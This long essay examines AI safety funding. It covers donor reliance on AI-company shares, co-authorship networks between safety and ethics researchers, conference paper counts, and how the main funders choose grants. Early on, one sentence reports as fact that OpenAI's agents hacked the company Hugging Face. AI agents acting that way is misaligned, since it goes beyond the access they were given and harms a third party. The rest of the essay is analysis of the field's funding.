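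Little of this money can move before 2027. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the co-founders may have to wait until November. Donor-advised funds hold charitable money until the donor chooses a recipient, and employees who put shares into them face no deadline for choosing one.

Thousands of new donors could make the field less dependent on one funder, since each can decide separately. But newly rich donors who know little about AI safety research will probably ask for advice. Longview already advises large donors, and Coefficient Giving announced in October that it was expanding its advisory service. If most of the new donors follow these two advisers, the field will have many more sources of money but few more people deciding independently how to spend it.

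The money could also disappear. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. For instance, Redwood helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Redwood's main funder expects the field's next donors to be people who got rich from AI.

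Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked several people with knowledge of the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One cited a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. An 80% fall would reduce Anthropic's $144 billion to about $29 billion, still a vast sum for this field, but it would also hit the OpenAI Foundation and perhaps the two largest individual donors. When FTX failed, other funders supported some of its grantees, but after a general crash, funders might all be cutting their budgets at once.

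A commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether this would matter, since safety funding might be worth much less if AI stalled. This is plausible for research on imminent dangers, but less convincing for slow, theoretical agendas, which would gain the most from extra time and would still need funding.

Dependence on AI wealth could also affect which research gets funded, because donors who hold AI shares would lose money if safety research led to strict limits on the companies. The grant records don't show whether this has influenced anyone, but some funders have taken precautions. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies, and by default donates its stakes to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest.

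Coefficient Giving is helping its grantees expand before the new donors arrive, because it reasons that money is worth more to the grantees now than in two years. The expansion also leaves them with larger payrolls to maintain. Redwood's new grant lasts two years and Epoch's lasts three, so both will have to replace very large grants by 2028 or 2029, whatever AI shares are worth by then.

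## What papers and co-authorship networks show about AI safety

Grant records leave out research that didn't need a safety funder's money. Published papers include some of this research, and their author lists show who worked together. Two large studies of conference papers are relevant to the role of intermediaries. One maps the co-authors who connect AI safety with AI ethics, and the other looks for the organisations and funders behind each safety paper.

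### Sorting papers into safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, mostly from systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate these researchers are from AI safety researchers, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025.

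They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched many irrelevant ones. A language model therefore screened the title and abstract of each matching paper and removed those that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers.

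Each paper's score is the share of its safety and ethics keyword matches that are for safety. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are classed as purely safety, those that score 0 as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author gets a score in the same way, based on all their papers. The network of authors includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51% of them are mixed.

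The keywords are a crude guide to which community a paper belongs to. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about the same technique can end up in different communities because of one word.

### How far apart the communities are

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-authorship ties that join two authors from the same community, which was 83.1%. If the communities were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%.

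Some of this homophily is automatic, however, because co-authors share at least one paper, which counts towards both their scores. Three people who write two safety papers together and nothing else count as three safety authors with three ties inside the safety community. A purely safety author can't have a purely ethics co-author, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. So every tie between the communities involves a mixed author whom the calculation assigned to one side. Since half the authors in the network are mixed, the two communities are probably less separate than a reader would infer from the 83.1% figure.

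Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two randomized versions of it. In one, they kept every tie and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but randomized whom the ties connected them to. The real network had much higher homophily than either, but neither comparison accounts for co-authors sharing papers. A fairer test would shuffle the labels on the papers and recalculate the authors' scores.

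Their second measure is the shortest path, the smallest number of co-authorship steps from one person to another. If Ann has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ann and Carla are two steps apart. The table shows how many pairs of authors are within a given number of steps of each other.

| Pair of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
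| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Among safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which indicates some separation. But two ethics authors are even less likely to be that close. At seven steps, the difference between safety–ethics pairs and the average for pairs within a community could be due to chance.

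### The best-connected 1%

In the study, the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors from the network and measured the share again.

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Scrambled ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
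| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the ties are scrambled, preserving only the fact that some people have many co-authors, the top 1% lie on 38.3% of the paths. Restoring the real ties, with their teams and laboratories, raises the share to 52.9% even when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. Only the last five percentage points of the 58% depend on who works on safety and who on ethics. Chance therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the same few people would lie on most of the paths between any two arbitrary halves of the network.

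Roytburg and Miller interpret the collapse after 100 removals as a sign that contact between the communities is fragile, but the share also falls to zero in both random networks. It measures how much traffic the best-connected authors carry, so removing them is bound to reduce it. Other paths survived, since 81.8% of those in the real network still ran through the top 5% of authors after 100 removals. The rise in homophily, from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals and to 90.7% after 400, is better evidence. It suggests that well-connected authors link the two communities more than other people do.

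### Does a central position bring influence?

A co-authorship tie shows only that two names appear on the same paper. A paper with thirty authors creates 435 ties, many of them between people who have barely spoken. A five-step path between two researchers means even less, because hardly anyone gets an introduction through four intermediaries.

The network also leaves out most of the intermediaries who might steer agendas. A grantmaker who turns down a project does not appear in the network for doing so. If a grantmaker introduces the ecologist to a machine-learning engineer and the two write a paper, the network shows only the tie between the two authors. A broker who brings people together is therefore less visible than a professor who puts his name on everything his laboratory publishes. To show that central authors have influence, a study would have to track what their colleagues work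 on after a central author leaves or changes topic.

The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is more than a structural hole that an introduction could fill. Roytburg and Miller describe two disputes behind it. Critics of AI safety argue that worrying about extinction diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

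Still, each side has findings that the other could use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) lists studies in which filters and training meant to make language models less toxic harmed speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety methods, but the papers present them as an ethics problem. Of 254 papers focused on race at ten conferences, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. A safety researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss this work.

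A map of AI safety's own agendas would be more useful for judging the field's brokers and gatekeepers, but the available one is small. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. A commenter on the post objected that the selection reflects what a few well-known people and groups treat as canon. If so, those people and groups will tend to appear at the centre of the map.

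### The rise of safety papers at conferences

The AI Safety Research Tracker covers far more papers. Its creators used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety, according to the creators' 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*.

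| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Four topics account for 73% of the safety papers: interpretability (657), training models to behave as intended (457), resistance to adversarial inputs (298) and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). Multi-agent safety, the ecologist's topic, has 45 papers and agent foundations has 27. AI control has only nine, although Redwood Research, the best-known laboratory working on it, received one of the field's largest grants in 2026.

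Silva found similar growth at ten conferences, where safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and a marked change in topics. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. The number of papers on it rose only from six to about eight, while other topics accounted for almost all of the field's growth.

### Who is behind the papers

The tracker's creators also searched the full texts for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. An AI model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve had a link to at least one name on the list.

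Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. The gap is wider than in the grant totals, partly because researchers usually thank a funder that paid for a particular project but may not mention one that covers their employer's general costs. The 120 papers are only a fifth of those with a link and about 5% of all the safety papers.

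MATS is counted as the host of 48 papers, more than any other organisation, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The counting rules favour MATS and Mila. A training programme such as MATS counts as the host even if it appears only in the acknowledgements, and the creators admit that they were lenient in crediting papers to Mila. A company counts as the host only if its own researchers led the work. If every paper with an author affiliated with a company is counted, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. AI companies may therefore be at least as important as philanthropists in deciding what the dedicated community publishes at these conferences.

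### Growth from outside the dedicated community

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. Papers with a link increased 30-fold, but papers without one increased from 4 to 804 and account for about 85% of the overall increase.

Nine papers are a weak starting point, but the fall doesn't depend on them, because about a third of the papers had a link even when 2019 and 2026 are both left out. Missed acknowledgements don't explain the fall either. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of links, and correcting for this raises the 2026 share only to about 17.5%. They also couldn't retrieve 45 of that year's papers, but the share would still be just under 20% if all 45 had a link.

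A bigger worry is that the list may omit newer organisations, which would make recent papers look more independent than they are. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical safety organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. But at 21% a year, staff would have roughly quadrupled in seven years, while the number of safety papers rose 111-fold. Even counting any that the list omits, dedicated organisations could hardly have produced most of the new papers.

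Automatic classification creates more serious uncertainty, because researchers disagree about what a safety paper is. Silva re-examined 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's language model had labelled as safety and, using a narrower definition, counted only 27.3% of them as safety papers. Most of the others were about general reliability or ordinary machine learning. Silva's count used a newer version of the tracker's AI model, so the two may share some mistakes. A model from a different family agreed with Silva's initial screening on 98% of papers, so the growth is probably not just one model's error.

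Most of the growth from outside could still come from borderline papers. A researcher who has spent years tricking image classifiers can switch to tricking chatbots, and the work then counts as AI safety. The tracker's creators scored each paper on how centrally it addresses safety, but did not report whether papers without a link scored lower.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a separate database of nearly 4,000 papers and the opinion that most of them are not substantive. On this view, academics write them to build reputations and get good jobs, and few of the papers make a catastrophe less likely. This is a newcomer's impression, and it doesn't rest on a comparison of papers from inside and outside the dedicated community. The standard for what counts as substantive also comes partly from that community. If its funders and mentors define which problems matter,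 research they didn't choose will tend to look irrelevant.

Another problem is that much of the dedicated community's work never reaches a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, and that the latest work often appears in preprints and blog posts. Of the 1,780 safety papers they assembled, 1,397 came from a list of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. This method has the opposite bias, because it finds few papers by people the community doesn't know.

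Conference counts therefore understate the community's share of safety research. If its members had published about 250 more papers elsewhere in 2026, and outsiders none, its share would return to a third, which is not implausible. But the decline would be an illusion only if the community had also published a growing proportion of its work outside conferences. That may be true of topics such as AI control, but interpretability, the largest topic in the tracker, does reach conferences.

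The dedicated community looks even smaller under a broader definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimates in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Its model includes anything commonly linked to safety or security and produces some false positives. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, the three largest producers are Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These institutions have many other sources of money, so a refusal from a safety funder would probably not stop most of their research.

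Publishing papers on an agenda is different from starting one. An outsider who writes the 600th interpretability paper may need nothing from the field's intermediaries but still follow a direction that a few insiders set. One could check this by identifying who wrote the first papers on each of the tracker's 17 topics, but conference data may lack the most important papers. The early "Circuits" articles on interpretability, for example, appeared in the online journal Distill. The database of nearly 4,000 papers at first contained nothing from Distill, which its author learned when a reader suggested adding the journal.

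## How AI safety grantmakers decide what to fund

AI safety funders differ in whether one grantmaker's support is enough to approve a proposal. Where it isn't, a proposal on an unfamiliar topic may fail even though one grantmaker likes it. Funders also differ in who initiates projects. The largest funder increasingly decides which organisations should exist and then looks for people to found them.

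### Open calls and active grantmaking

Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of up to 300 words. Most areas were specific, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, but one was for new "moonshots" for aligning AI systems far more capable than people. None concerned the collapse of groups of trading agents, so the ecologist would have had to adapt her idea to a listed area or submit it as a moonshot. Coefficient Giving's later *Request for Proposals* on AI governance accepted expressions of interest from individuals and organisations worldwide until 25 January 2026.

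Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, explained in May 2026 where its grants come from. Some begin as proposals, which the investigating grantmaker often helps reshape. Others renew support for past grantees, especially those that could grow. The rest come from active grantmaking, which includes helping new projects start quickly. He said such projects could fill gaps such as the need for a credible scorecard for AI companies and for more specialised outside auditors.

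Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications. Muehlhauser's team closed a request for proposals, probably the one on governance, to free up time for recruiting, although he would have preferred enough staff to do both. He reasoned that powerful AI might arrive soon and that nobody had sent good applications for many of the gaps. Closing the request makes newcomers more dependent on staff having heard of them.

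Few people decide what AI safety work to fund. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If each grantmaker moved $30 million to $100 million a year, 10 to 33 people could distribute the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. By one outside estimate, about 30 of its staff work on AI safety grants.

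Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. It changed its approval structure to give more say to the people who know most about a grant. If each person independently approves 60% of ideas, as in the earlier example, 36% of ideas pass when two approvals are required, compared with 8% when five are. The change therefore helps unusual projects that already have an enthusiastic investigator, but not those that no investigator has picked up. Faster decisions may also leave less time to learn about an unfamiliar subject. Coefficient Giving approved the grant for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, but Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, which probably made his ability easier to judge than an unknown ecologist's.

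### How much of Resolution already existed

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, which first launched as Sequent. Resolution looks for principled reasons to trust that an AI system will behave well in situations where it hasn't been tested. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and plans to use AI to automate much of the work. The grant consists of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with the founders.

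Most of the ideas were older than the organisation. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, had worked on debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise them. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and several members of the institute's alignment team joined him. The other founders came from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to AI safety. The two teams had already worked together.

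Smaller funders had supported Timaeus for three years. Manifund's regrantors gave the first $143,000 in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $343,000 in 2024 and $276,000 in 2025. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland also listed a project on Manifund in late 2024. These sums are tiny next to $160 million, but they kept the team together long enough for the largest funder to expand it.

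The founders also seem to have chosen the scale. When they announced the organisation, they hoped to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They argued that no large organisation for alignment theory existed, and that separate groups exchanging ideas every six months would have too few exchanges before superintelligence arrived. Coefficient Giving made the merger possible at this size, and it may have encouraged the founders to think bigger, as it says it does with other grantees. But the public accounts don't suggest that its staff came up with the research ideas. Without the grant, work on debate and singular learning theory would probably have continued in smaller teams, with fewer attempts to combine them.

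The grant has also created new intermediaries. Irving and his research directors will decide which other branches of theory to add, and they have a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere. They invite people with promising areas to contact them. Each director will have considerable freedom over research and hiring, but the founders don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. They acknowledge that recruiting experienced researchers, whom other new organisations also need, may reduce opportunities for people who need mentoring.

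### Project Tailwind

Resolution's founders had a plan and a team before they had a funder. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to look for founders at an earlier stage. *Project Tailwind* (2026) asks for people to take on critical problems "that no one owns". The smallest grants, of $200,000 to $2 million, pay for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team, and recipients don't need to have set up an organisation. Founders can then seek up to $20 million to launch one, and $200 million or more to expand it.

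Applicants to Coefficient Giving first submit an idea, according to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Staff invite promising candidates to write a proposal, then hold a short pitch meeting with the strongest, some of whom can skip the proposal. The funder publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see but also welcomes better ideas. It automatically rejects submissions that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI or that its software identifies as AI-generated, and it doesn't promise to answer everyone.

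The ecologist could pass the filter if she argued that a collapse among AI agents might cause a catastrophe. If she described her work as a way to prevent expensive market failures, she might be filtered out before anyone considered the science. The funder's view of which harms matter therefore restricts applicants more than the list of initiatives does.

Coefficient Giving is also searching for founders through other people. *About Project Tailwind* announces a talent scouts programme, a bounty for successful referrals, and more direct outreach. The bounty gives brokers a reason to make introductions even if doing so makes brokers less necessary. But people can refer only those they know, so referrals may mostly bring in people already connected to the field.

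Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that founders talk to people working on their problem before starting something new. Founders may learn that an existing organisation could do the work better, and the funder is willing to pay for a new team there instead. This advice could prevent a lot of duplicated work. It also gives established researchers an early chance to discourage a rival, which matters if outsiders to AI safety are as easily deterred as the life scientists whom Azoulay and colleagues studied.

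### The S-process, with three evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) starts its process with "speculators", people chosen by its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, or an SFF adviser to approve fast, early grants. SFF's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* reports about 20 speculators with a combined budget of about $10 million. Applicants who receive one of these grants are guaranteed a place in the main round. Evaluators can add applicants who were refused one, but rarely do. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had received a speculation grant, though this doesn't show how many applicants the speculators turned down.

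The evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant. For each application they assess, they estimate how much good each additional dollar would do. They then discuss and revise these estimates. Tallinn similarly estimates how much money to entrust to each evaluator.

In a simplified example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each control $100,000. They rate the value of a dollar to each of three projects, once for the project's first $100,000 and once for its next $100,000.

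| Evaluator | Interpretability lab | Evaluations group | Ecologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, then 5 | 6, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| Ben | 8, then 4 | 7, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| Chloe | 5, then 2 | 4, then 1 | 9, then 6 |
| Average | 7.3, then 3.7 | 5.7, then 2.0 | 3.3, then 2.0 |

A committee that pooled the $300,000 and followed the averages would give the lab $200,000 and the evaluations group $100,000. The ecologist would get nothing, because her first $100,000 has an average rating of 3.3, below the 3.7 for the lab's second $100,000.

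With separate budgets, Ana and Ben both want to fund the lab first, so each gives it $50,000. Both would then rather give the evaluations group its first $100,000 than give the lab a second $100,000, so each gives the group their remaining $50,000. Chloe gives her whole $100,000 to the ecologist. Each project ends up with $100,000, although two of the three evaluators thought the ecologist's idea was almost worthless.

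How much Tallinn trusts each evaluator also affects the result. If he gave Chloe only $50,000 and the others $125,000 each, the ecologist would get $50,000 and the lab $150,000. An applicant with one strong supporter therefore depends on the donor's opinion of that supporter.

### What the evaluators' votes look like in practice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system is designed to generally favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes. Evaluators can publicly disown a grant, but this doesn't stop it. Two did so for the Charter Cities Institute, which was still recommended for $119,000.

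In 2024 and 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided twelve evaluators into a Main Track of six and two tracks of three, one for freedom and one for fairness. It also created a "synthetic mean" evaluator, which distributes some money by averaging everyone's estimates. The table shows some of the amounts in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
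|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems (ACS) | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 | $706,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

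PIBBSS studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, so it is one of the organisations most likely to appreciate an ecologist. Almost all of its recommended funding came from the three Freedom evaluators. It received nothing in the synthetic mean column, which averages all twelve evaluators. By contrast, most of the funding for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, came from that average.

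MIRI's figures look similar to those of PIBBSS but are harder to interpret, because two of the six Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and may not have been free to support it. The totals also include money that Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. About $994,000 of the PIBBSS recommendation was a matching pledge of this kind, and enthusiasm from one track's evaluators was enough to win it.

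Rejected applicants can reapply in a later round, when some of the evaluators will probably be different. The fund's recommendation for ACS rose elevenfold, from $64,000 in 2024 to $706,000 in 2025, while its total recommendations less than doubled. At least two of the three Freedom evaluators served in both years, so the increase might be due to the third evaluator, a better application or a change of mind.

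The S-process has also helped an agenda that is out of fashion elsewhere. In 2025 it recommended about $1.2 million for the work of the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Sam Eisenstat and John Wentworth, who all do mathematical research related to agent foundations. However, the fund can't support independent researchers directly. The ecologist would need a charity to receive the money for her, and she might also lack an introduction to one.

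### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's team helped build the software for the S-process, and in 2026 he launched a version that more donors can use. As Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), each evaluator ranks projects by priority and says when money for one would do more good elsewhere. Donors can make their own rankings, follow evaluators, or do both.

Donors who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million and would give an ecologist up to $100,000, and another has $1 million and would give her up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the next $50,000 alone. The ecologist gets $150,000, the amount the smaller donor wanted her to have, and nobody can block the grant.

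Habryka intends to drop the rule that applicants need a speculation grant for full consideration. That would help the ecologist, who might not have got one. But Habryka has also dropped the requirement for every evaluator to look at every application, and encourages evaluators to stick to subjects they know. A screening team reads everything, but if no evaluator knows about fisheries, the ecologist's proposal may get no further attention.

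Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so someone who attracts $1 million receives $20,000. The fee pays for careful work that evaluators might otherwise struggle to find time for. It also rewards them for persuading donors, and an evaluator with unusual tastes may attract little money unless a donor shares those tastes. Habryka selects the evaluators himself, except for those whom donors bring.

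The platform has imported applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund so that applicants don't have to write the same thing again. Evaluators can read one another's assessments, and in future rounds they will also see past comments about an organisation. Sharing criticism can prevent mistakes, but one evaluator's bad impression of an applicant may also influence all the others. The first recommendations were due on 22 October 2026, so it is too early to judge what kinds of research the platform will support.

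### One regrantor or an average score

Manifund's procedure needs the fewest people, since a single regrantor can approve a grant, often in days. Proposals are public, so if one regrantor ignores the ecologist's, another regrantor or any donor who visits the site can still find it. The main limit is money. A few regrantors could fund the start of Timaeus but could not have paid for Resolution.

The Long-Term Future Fund, now closed, used a committee. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. The average had to pass a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for much of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9. Under the 2.9 threshold, a project that three managers each scored at 3 would pass, but one with scores of 5, 1 and 1 would average 2.3 and fail, even though one manager had given it the highest possible score.

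This fund nevertheless had a reputation for supporting newcomers. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argues that the field needs a funder that can assess early-stage technical researchers outside major institutions. The ARM Fund grew out of the LTFF, and its *Our grantmaking process* compares the approach to venture capital, in which a few large successes make up for many failures. It says the team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos about AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of explaining technical work outside academic papers. A committee that averages its scores can therefore still make unusual grants if its members share an unusual taste.

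### The Alignment Project's expert review

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has the selection process closest to that of a public research council. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

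The first stage eliminated about seven in eight applicants, and the second accepted more than half of the rest. Applicants therefore got help with their proposals only after the hardest step. If the ecologist wrote her first submission in language that confused AI researchers, she would probably never reach the people who could help her rewrite it.

The programme's awards extend to other disciplines, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One went to a team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices and are now applying that work to AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the training of AI models more predictable. These awards may not be typical, because the recipients are distinguished and the institute chose them as illustrations. They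 suggest that a formal process can accept ideas from outside AI safety when the applicants have strong reputations, which is easier than accepting them from unknown applicants.

Who judges applications may matter as much as how the process is structured. Irving and colleagues from the team that ran the Alignment Project now lead Resolution, where they want to support research that also draws on learning theory, game theory and economics. An applicant they rejected at the Alignment Project might later be judged by them again at Resolution.

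### Why grantmakers are scarce

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and that the funder regularly hires fewer people than it planned.

The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the SFF's evaluators in 2024, found this hard to understand. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The SFF hires people with varied backgrounds for a month or two, and these evaluators direct millions of dollars to organisations like these that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the SFF is doing harm and should stop.

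Muehlhauser replied that an organisation might lack money even when Coefficient Giving thinks well of it, for four reasons:

- It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving.
- It may be able to do some good with more money, but less than the same money would do elsewhere.
- It may only recently have become able to spend more, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
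- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

He added that most of the new employees' time, at least on his team, would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which takes much longer than choosing among applications. As far as he knew, nearly all SFF grants were made by choosing among applications. SFF evaluators can invite organisations to apply, but inviting them is much less work than designing an organisation and recruiting its founder.

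Muehlhauser's distinction answers part of Alexander's argument, since people who are good at choosing among established groups may be no good at starting new ones. But the third and fourth reasons concern ordinary assessments that staff have no time to make. Temporary evaluators could do some of that work, as they do at the SFF, leaving permanent staff more time to look for founders, but the evaluators would be less well informed. Muehlhauser said he knew of private information that made him doubtful about some SFF grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have supported them.

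The SFF's own figures support Alexander's claim that gaps exist, but not his claim about their size. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculates how another $15 million would have been divided according to its evaluators' ratings. METR would have received $1.21 million more, Palisade $460,000, Tarbell $380,000 and MATS $220,000. These sums are far below $10 million each, but the calculation spread a limited budget over more than 50 projects, so it can't show how much any one of them could have used.

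One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the SFF which of the four reasons applied to each organisation. The SFF could then avoid groups that Coefficient Giving had doubts about and concentrate on those it hadn't had time for. But the two funders would then share more information and possibly the same blind spots, so an applicant whom Coefficient Giving had misjudged would benefit less from having a second funder.

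Alexander also asked about hiring. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues had said that grantmakers needed about six years of work experience, which would explain why so few qualified. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four successful grantmakers his team had hired early in their careers. Another commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but if a funder recruits from a narrow group, adding more grantmakers will do less to widen the range of ideas it supports.

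### Whether funders should use formal criteria

People who argue about scarcity take grantmakers' judgement for granted. In a 2025 series on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) argued that grantmakers rely far too much on their own judgement. CAIP, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, closed after it ran out of money, so he had a personal interest in the question. But he also had relevant experience from five years of running competitions for homelessness grants.

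Those competitions used written scoring sheets. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the outcomes the organisers couldn't count. Applicants knew the rules beforehand and could see everyone's scores afterwards.

He looked for anything similar among five AI safety funders and found almost nothing. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy work in its rejection but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes" and its lobbying record, and gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that other opportunities were more promising. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. The SFF did give feedback from individual evaluators, one of whom admitted to relying mainly on the opinions of people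 in Washington. This suggests that evaluators with separate budgets don't always judge independently.

Under his proposal, a grantmaker could overrule the scores but would have to write down why. Otherwise, he argued, grantmakers with a research background would tend to favour research over lobbying without noticing. He estimated that designing and explaining scoring sheets for AI governance would cost Open Philanthropy about $600,000 a year, or roughly 0.6% of what it gave in that area.

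He sent the five funders a draft before publishing. Several corrected details, but by his account none of the corrections changed his conclusion. Individual grantmakers had already given him their objections:

- A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said that the fund deliberately included people with different principles.
- Another manager there had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He had since decided that such estimates were too difficult, and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative guesses.
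- A third grantmaker worried that applicants would manipulate any published target. If a funder counted meetings with Congress, lobbyists would arrange hundreds of useless ones.

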